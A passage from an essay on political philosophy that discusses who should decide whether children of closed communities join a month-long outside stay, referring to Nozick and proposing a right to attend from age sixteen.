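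Somebody else has to decide for children. If parents can refuse, the test will miss the closed communities that worried Nozick. If the state can overrule parents, it can remove children from any community it dislikes, at first for a month. A less drastic rule would give everyone the right to attend from the age of sixteen without their parents' permission. They would be guaranteed a place to stay and the right to go home at any time, though some sixteen-year-olds would still not dare to ask.
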